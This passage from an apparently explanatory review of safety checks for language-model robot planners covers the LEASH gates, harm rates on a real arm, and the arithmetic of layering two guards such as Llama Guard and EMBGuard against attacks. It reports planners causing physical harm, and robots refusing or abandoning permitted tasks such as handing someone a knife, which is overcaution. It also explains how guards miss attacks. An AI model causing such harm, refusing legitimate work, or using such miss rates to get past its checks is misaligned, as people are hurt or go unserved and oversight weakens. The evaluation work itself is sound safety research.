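| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

For Astra and Sol, LEASH increased the average time per run by less than 2%, from 245 to 249 seconds. Unlike RoboSafe in the guardrail benchmark, LEASH reduced harm without reducing the number of tasks completed.

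On the real arm, Astra, Sol, Gemini and Claude Opus 5.5 each caused harm in two to five of 13 runs without LEASH and in none with it. Thirteen runs are too few to show that the risk is close to zero, because a planner that caused harm 20% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing all 13 without harm.

Each of these four planners succeeded safely in 11 runs with LEASH. All four failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand someone a small knife. The robot often refused to start or moved the knife away without finishing. The planners had also failed both tasks without LEASH, so the gates weren't the only cause.

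Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, found that adding safeguards to robots that apply force to people's bodies reduced helpful as well as harmful behaviour.

It is unclear how much of LEASH's benefit came from the gates. The planners without LEASH didn't receive the 13 safety rules, so the rules alone might have prevented some of the harm. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe tasks, and the planner refused the rest in the runs with Astra and Sol. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a version with the rules but no gates, which would have separated the two effects.

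### What a second check can add

A second check catches some attacks that the first one misses, but it also raises false alarms of its own. If two guards make independent errors and either can block an instruction, then

attacks missed = *m*₁ × *m*₂

safe instructions blocked = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

where *m* is the share of attacks that each guard misses and *f* is its false-alarm rate. Suppose a defender uses Llama Guard on requests and EMBGuard on plans. With the benchmark's figures for GPT-4o, the pair would miss about 15% of attacks (0.400 × 0.380) and block about 33% of safe instructions.

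The real pair would probably miss more, because both guards read text and may overlook the same attacks. If every attack that EMBGuard missed at the plan stage had also got past Llama Guard, the pair would miss 38%. A second guard is more useful if it has different information, such as the route the robot is about to take or a new image taken just before it opens its gripper.

RoboRisk's results also support keeping a collision filter underneath the other checks. On the real arm, Grok 4.7 still caused harm in five of 13 runs with LEASH, down from ten without it. Some of the remaining harm came from unstable movement, and in physical trials the arm hit the table and a camera. A language-based gate may approve a sensible action that the robot then carries out badly. A collision filter could prevent many of those impacts, and the gates could stop harmful actions that involve no impact, such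 as placing a phone in water.
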